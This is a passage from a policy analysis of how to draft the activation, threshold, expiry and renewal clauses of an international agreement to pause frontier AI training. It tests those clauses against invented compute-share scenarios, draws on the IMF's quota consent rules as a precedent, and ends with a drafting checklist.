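| Position of the state | Threshold | Sign now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, expects a concession | Constant | 10 | 13 | Wait |
| Pivotal, expects a concession | Rising | 10 | 7.8 | Sign |
| Pivotal, no frontier AI companies | Falling | 10 | 8 | Sign |
| Pivotal, could race ahead | Falling | 10 | 12 | Wait |
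| Far from the threshold | Constant | 2.6 | 2.4 | Sign |
| Far from the threshold | Rising | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| Far from the threshold | Falling | 4.76 | 4.8 | Wait, narrowly |

The last row assumes that the lower threshold raises the chance of a pause to 60 percent without this state's early signature and 62 percent with it. The pause becomes more likely, but each early signature raises its chance by less.

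A falling threshold thus puts pressure on the holdouts that matter least. Trade restrictions could change this. A strong AI power would do better to sign if it lost more than 2 points by staying outside the pause. Import bans might cause a loss that large for a medium-sized country, but probably not for the United States or China, which have large home markets and could retaliate.

On balance, a threshold that rises moderately, in steps announced well in advance, works best in the model. The rise gives pivotal states a reason to join sooner, and a ceiling keeps the threshold within reach for the others. However, the percentages behind this result are invented, and for a coalition with few members, discouragement would be a greater risk than holdouts.

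### A sample threshold clause

This clause could replace the 75 percent condition in the sample activation clause. The figures are placeholders.

> The signatories meet the activation condition when all other states together hold no more than 4.4 million H100-equivalents or 5 percent of world AI compute, whichever is larger. An expert panel shall review the 4.4 million figure every year. The signatories may lower it by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect six months later. An increase in either figure applies only to signatories that accept it in writing, and all other states count as outsiders for that purpose.

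If the world stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will be about 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, so the threshold would start at 90 percent. If the stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would reach its ceiling of 95 percent after about nine months and stay there.

Raising and lowering the threshold need different procedures because they expose signatories to different risks. Lowering it can make a government stop training while more rivals remain outside the agreement than it had accepted, so a lower threshold should not bind a government that voted against it. Raising it can delay a pause but doesn't create that risk.

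A signatory that regrets its pledge might vote for a tighter condition just to prevent the pause. The six-month delay limits this tactic because the old figure still applies during those months, which gives the other governments time to find the last signature they need.

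## Combining the three clauses and testing them against possible futures

An expiry date, an updating schedule and a threshold rule can each look sensible alone but work badly together. A drafter can find such problems before governments sign by writing out the whole clause, assuming several futures for world compute, and checking which states could start the pause in each year of each future.

### Three complete clauses

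The figures in these clauses are placeholders.

**Clause A: fixed threshold, frozen shares, no expiry**

> Each signatory shall halt every AI training run above 10²⁵ FLOP from the thirtieth day after the signatories together hold at least 85 percent of world AI compute, based on the Annex's shares as of 31 December 2026.

**Clause B: fixed threshold, yearly updates, three-year expiry**

> Each signatory shall halt every AI training run above 10²⁵ FLOP from the thirtieth day after the latest official figures show that the signatories together hold at least 85 percent of world AI compute. Every 30 April, the Secretariat shall publish figures for the previous 31 December. Once the signatories have met this condition, it remains met. If they have not met it by the end of 31 December 2029, this pledge lapses.

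**Clause C: limit on outside compute, yearly updates, renewable expiry**

> Each signatory shall halt every AI training run above 10²⁵ FLOP from the thirtieth day after the condition is met. The condition is met when the latest official figures show that all other states together hold no more than 4.4 million H100-equivalents or 5 percent of world AI compute, whichever is larger. Every 30 April, the Secretariat shall publish figures for the previous 31 December. Once met, the condition remains met. If it is not met by the end of 31 December 2029, this pledge lapses, but each signatory may renew its own pledge once before then, until 31 December 2032.

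B and C contain a latch but not the sample updating clause's recount, so the tests below depend only on the published figures.

The clauses determine when a pause begins, but a full agreement would also have to specify what the pause involves. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime that bans training above a compute limit, monitors chips for forbidden training, and tracks chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. That tracking would make compute shares much easier to count, but the activation condition requires the count before the regime exists. The paper adds that if catastrophically dangerous AI systems already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, the use of finished models. Clause A could take effect in 2035 and halt training when the more urgent problem was models that companies had already trained.

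### Three invented futures

All three futures start at the end of 2026 with 72 percent of world compute in the United States, 10 percent in China and 18 percent elsewhere. World compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing by You's estimate.

- **US growth:** The United States takes 78 percent of new compute each year, as 何 reported for early 2026. China takes 6 percent and the rest of the world 16 percent.
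- **China doubles:** China's share rises in equal steps to 20 percent by the end of 2029. The United States and the rest of the world lose share in proportion to their size.
- **Others reach 30 percent:** The rest of the world rises in equal steps to 30 percent by the end of 2029, while the United States and China lose share in proportion.

The table gives the official shares of the United States, China and the rest of the world, in that order, from the date of publication.

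| Future | April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 | April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 72 / 10 / 18 | 75.6 / 7.6 / 16.8 | 77.0 / 6.6 / 16.3 | 77.6 / 6.3 / 16.1 |
| China doubles | 72 / 10 / 18 | 69.3 / 13.3 / 17.3 | 66.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 | 64 / 20 / 16 |
| Others reach 30 percent | 72 / 10 / 18 | 68.5 / 9.5 / 22 | 65.0 / 9.0 / 26 | 61.5 / 8.5 / 30 |

The last two futures are more extreme than at least one published forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, projects that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent of world compute, Europe about 5 percent, other regions 11 percent and the United States just under 70 percent. It measures compute in gigawatts of power, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. In a more ambitious version, Europe reaches 15 percent, with most of the gain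 coming from the American share, and the regions outside the United States and China have about a quarter in total.

To double its share by the end of 2029, China would have to take about 16 percent of new compute in 2027 and 22 percent in 2029. It could hardly do this without foreign chips, given how little Huawei produces. To reach 30 percent, other regions would have to take 25 percent of new compute in 2027 and 33 percent in 2029. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states could account for 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips, so most of the increase would have to come from elsewhere.

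Slow construction in the United States could help those regions. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled how profitable a data centre would be in different countries and found that construction speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking doesn't predict market shares, but it suggests that queues for grid connections could move a lot of investment abroad.

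### Which coalitions could start the pause

The next table gives test results for five coalitions: the United States with half or all of the rest of the world, the United States with China, and both countries with half or three-quarters of the rest. Each year runs from one publication date to the next, except 2029, which ends when the pledges expire.

| Clause | Future | Who could start the pause, and when | Pivotal | Who gains by waiting |
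|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | US and all of the rest, or US, China and half of the rest: any year | US | US, since its veto never expires |
| B | US growth | Same two coalitions: 2027–29. US and half of the rest: 2029 | US | US, which needs fewer allies each year |
| B | China doubles | US and all of the rest: 2027–28. US, China and half of the rest: 2027–29 | US; China from April 2029 | China |
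| B | Others reach 30 percent | US and all of the rest, or US, China and half of the rest: 2027–29 | US | Countries outside the US and China that are building fast |
| C | US growth, or China doubles | US and all of the rest, or US, China and half of the rest: 2027. US, China and three-quarters of the rest: 2027–29 | US; China from April 2028 | China |
| C | Others reach 30 percent | All three coalitions in the row above: 2027 only | US; China from April 2028; any other group with over 5 percent | China and large builders elsewhere |

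The United States and China can't start the pause by themselves under any of the clauses. They begin 3 points short of 85 percent, and if other regions reach 30 percent, they will be 11 points short by April 2029. A drafter who thinks those two countries are enough should name them and set a lower percentage.

#### Clause A

Clause A's shares never change, so the same coalitions can meet it in every future, but the pause they start may cover much less compute. Suppose China's share doubles, and the United States and all other countries complete their coalition without it at the end of 2029. The Annex would still list them as holding 90 percent of world compute, although they would hold only 80. China, the only country outside the pause, would have about 138 million H100-equivalents, three times the world's stock at the end of 2026. Even if world compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, China would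 have about 30 million.

Not all of that compute would go into frontier training. Epoch AI thinks the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute today. But a government or company could reassign chips that now serve customers, and a pause elsewhere would give it a good reason to.

#### Clause B

With yearly updates, that coalition would no longer satisfy Clause B after 30 April 2029, when its official share drops to 83.3 percent. China would then have a veto for the last eight months of the pledge.

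China therefore has little reason to sign earlier. If the others start the pause without China, it can keep training while they stop, and if they don't, it can ask for a concession after April 2029. In the earlier model of signing now or waiting, staying out and holding out for a large concession were both worth more than signing at once. Holding out is risky if the coalition may collapse, but China would only need to hold out for a few months.

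In the US growth future, the same updates weaken the bargaining position of American allies. In 2027 the United States needs another 13 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters of the compute held by countries other than itself and China. By April 2029 it needs 8 points, about half of those countries' compute, and can choose among several possible partners. Allies that want something in return for signing should therefore ask early.

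#### Clause C

Clause C is the only one that limits how much compute outsiders can have, and it quickly becomes hard to meet. In April 2027 the limit of 4.4 million H100-equivalents is 10 percent of the world total, so China could stay out and the clause would only just be met. A year later the limit is higher, but it is only 5 percent of a much larger total. The clause then can't be met in any of the three futures if China stays out, or if any other group with more than 5 percent does.

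Two coalitions qualify only in 2027, and they do so only because the official figures are four months old. In the US growth future, the world stock would be about 36 percent larger by 30 April 2027 than at the end of 2026, and the required share would already be about 92.6 percent. Both coalitions would fail a recount on that day.

The limit on outside compute also doesn't measure how evenly compute is divided among the signatories. The United States, China and three-quarters of the rest hold about 96 percent of compute in April 2029 whether China's share has shrunk to 6.6 percent or risen to 16.7 percent. At 6.6 percent, China has 9 percent as much compute as the United States, and at 16.7 percent it has a quarter as much. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up by cheating in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes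 about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China would have much less compute than the United States in both cases, but inspections would have to be stricter if its share had risen.

### How the rules interfere with each other

#### A rising threshold can outrun new signatures

Suppose the US growth future comes true and governments sign steadily. The United States and China have signed by April 2027, half of the rest by April 2028, three-quarters by April 2029 and, if the pledge is renewed, nine-tenths by April 2030. The table compares the signatories' combined share of compute with a fixed 90 percent threshold, with Clause C, and with a version of Clause C with only the limit of 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

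| Figures published | Signatories' share | Fixed threshold | Clause C | Clause C without the 5 percent option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 82.0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| April 2028 | 91.6% | 90%, met | 95% | 96% |
| April 2029 | 95.9% | – | 95%, met | 98.4% |
| April 2030 | 98.4% | – | – | 99.4% |

The coalition grows every year, but without the 5 percent option it never reaches the rising threshold. A three-year pledge would lapse even though almost every important state had joined, and renewing it wouldn't help. Clause C as drafted works in its last year because its threshold stops rising at 95 percent.

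If other regions reach 30 percent, the same signatures give only 93.5 percent in April 2029, and the pledge fails unless governments renew it. By April 2030 the signatories would have 97 percent and could start the pause. Renewal therefore helps when the threshold has a ceiling and new signatories are still joining.

#### An update near the deadline gives states a reason to wait

A state that could complete the coalition at the end of February may prefer to wait for the April figures. It might learn from them that no other state can take its place, and it could then ask for a concession. If it values the pause at 2 points a year more than a race, a two-month delay loses it a third of a point. For a concession worth 5 points, it should wait if the chance of learning this is above about 7 percent. At the end of August, the next figures are eight months away, so the chance would have to be above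 about 27 percent.

If the pledge expired on 31 May, the others would have only a month after the update to find an alternative or agree on a concession. Clauses B and C are better because they leave eight months between the last update and the expiry date. A drafter who moves one of these dates should check the other.

Naming the United States and China in the clause removes this reason for them to wait, because new figures can't change whether the coalition needs them. However, it also gives each country a veto from the first day.

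#### A latch can lock in an outdated result

In the "China doubles" future, the last country outside China signs Clause B on 1 March 2029. The latest official figures, from the end of 2027, put the coalition's compute share at 86.7 percent, so the pause begins on 31 March. The coalition's real share on 1 March is about 82.8 percent. New figures published on 30 April put its share at the end of 2028 at 83.3 percent, but the latch keeps the pause in force.

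A recount as of the day of the last signature would have prevented this. Removing the latch would not be a good fix, because the pause would then end after a month.

Inspection rules written at signing can go out of date in the same way. In Gan's example, a standard of detecting secret training within a year is good enough when a pause starts. Twelve months into the pause, a cheater needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who find the violation after ten months meet the standard but are too late. Governments should therefore review the inspection rules even if the latch prevents them from reconsidering the pause.

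#### Easy renewal can make a deadline meaningless

The International Monetary Fund has a rule that combines frozen shares with a renewable deadline. In December 2023 its governors proposed raising every member's quota by half. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) explains that the increases take effect only after members that held 85 percent of quotas on 7 November 2023 have agreed in writing. A second condition concerns a separate set of credit lines. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had agreed. The United States had not, and its quota is large enough to block the increase.

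The original deadline was 15 November 2024. The IMF's Executive Board has repeatedly extended it by six months, each time shortly before it ran out. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2026) records the fourth extension, approved on 8 May 2026, which ran until 15 November. The same decisions also extended the consent period for the quota increases agreed in 2010, to which two members had still not consented in October 2025.

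A deadline that a board can always extend puts little pressure on a member with a veto. The Fund could also wait because most of its lenders had agreed to extend temporary loans until the quota increase took effect. States waiting for a pause would have no such substitute. Clause C avoids repeated extensions by allowing each signatory only one renewal and stating the final date in the text.

### Which results depend on the starting figures

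Whether China has a veto can depend on how officials measure compute. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents and 11.5 percent in gigawatts, and 何 reports 18 percent by number of chips. The Federal Reserve also warns that figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds, which is another reason to test higher values. The next table shows how the results above would change.

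| Changed assumption | Result that changes |
|---|---|
| China starts with 5 percent | The others can meet Clause C without China as long as its share doesn't rise. Doubling brings it only to 10 percent, so it never gets a veto under Clause B. |
| China starts with 18 percent | China has a veto under all three clauses from the first day. Under Clause A it keeps that veto permanently. |
| US starts with 75 percent, China with 15 and the rest with 10 | The US and China can start the pause by themselves in 2027 under any of the clauses, though under Clause C with nothing to spare. |
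| World compute grows 3.3-fold in 2026 instead of 2.6-fold | Clause C starts at 92.2 percent instead of 90. The two coalitions that could meet it only in 2027 no longer can. |
| World compute grows 2.2-fold a year after 2026 | In the US growth future, the US and half of the rest just miss the threshold of Clause B in 2029, with 84.97 percent instead of 85.2. |
| World compute grows 1.5-fold a year after 2026 | Clause C requires 93.3 percent in April 2028 instead of 95. If other regions are on course for 30 percent, the US, China and three-quarters of the rest can meet it for another year. |

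The third row uses Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters by location, in which the United States had about three-quarters of capacity and China had 15 percent. That count is older and covers only known clusters, but using it reverses the finding that the two countries need others. Growth rates matter less than starting shares in these tests, except under Clause C, which contains an absolute number of chips. Even under that clause, growth makes little difference once the threshold has reached 95 percent.

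Growth could realistically slow. Europe 2031 projects that the growth factor will fall from about 2.2 a year now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Drafters should therefore not rely on fast growth to correct a bad starting figure.

The United States keeps its veto under all these changes. The other countries could meet an 85 percent threshold without it only if its share fell to 15 percent, and its lowest share in the three futures is 61.5 percent.

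### A checklist in drafting order

Each choice limits the later ones, so it is best to make them in this order. A drafter who changes one choice should remake the ones that follow it.

| Step | Possible fault | Sign that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define compute | The unit decides who has a veto | A state is above the blocking share in one unit and below it in another | Put one unit in the text, and say whether chips count by owner or by location |
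| 2. Name essential states | The pause starts without a main rival | A coalition without the US or China meets the condition in some future | Name both countries |
| 3. Choose the threshold | A minor state can block the pause, or one state can start it alone | A single state's projected share exceeds 100 percent minus the threshold, or the threshold itself | Lower the threshold in the first case and raise it in the second |
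| 4. Date the shares | Old shares hide a fall in coverage | Official and real coverage differ by more than about 3 points before expiry | Update the shares every year without a vote |
| 5. Limit outside compute | The threshold rises faster than states sign | The coalition grows each year in the test but never meets the condition | Add a ceiling, such as 95 percent |
| 6. Add a latch | An outdated figure starts a pause that later figures can't end | A signature just before an update succeeds, but the same signature just after it fails | Recount as of the day of the last signature |
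| 7. Set the expiry date | States wait for new figures and then bargain against the deadline | The last update comes less than six months before expiry | Move the expiry date or the update |
| 8. Allow renewal | The deadline puts no pressure on anyone | A board or a simple majority can extend it repeatedly | Allow one renewal per signatory and state the final date |
| 9. Check the training limit | The pause forbids far more than governments intended | On the expiry date, the largest cluster could reach the limit within an hour | Shorten the term, or agree now on how far the limit may change |
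| 10. Vary the figures | The result depends on one uncertain estimate | A plausible change in starting shares or growth gives a different state a veto | Name the states that must join, or move the threshold further from their shares |
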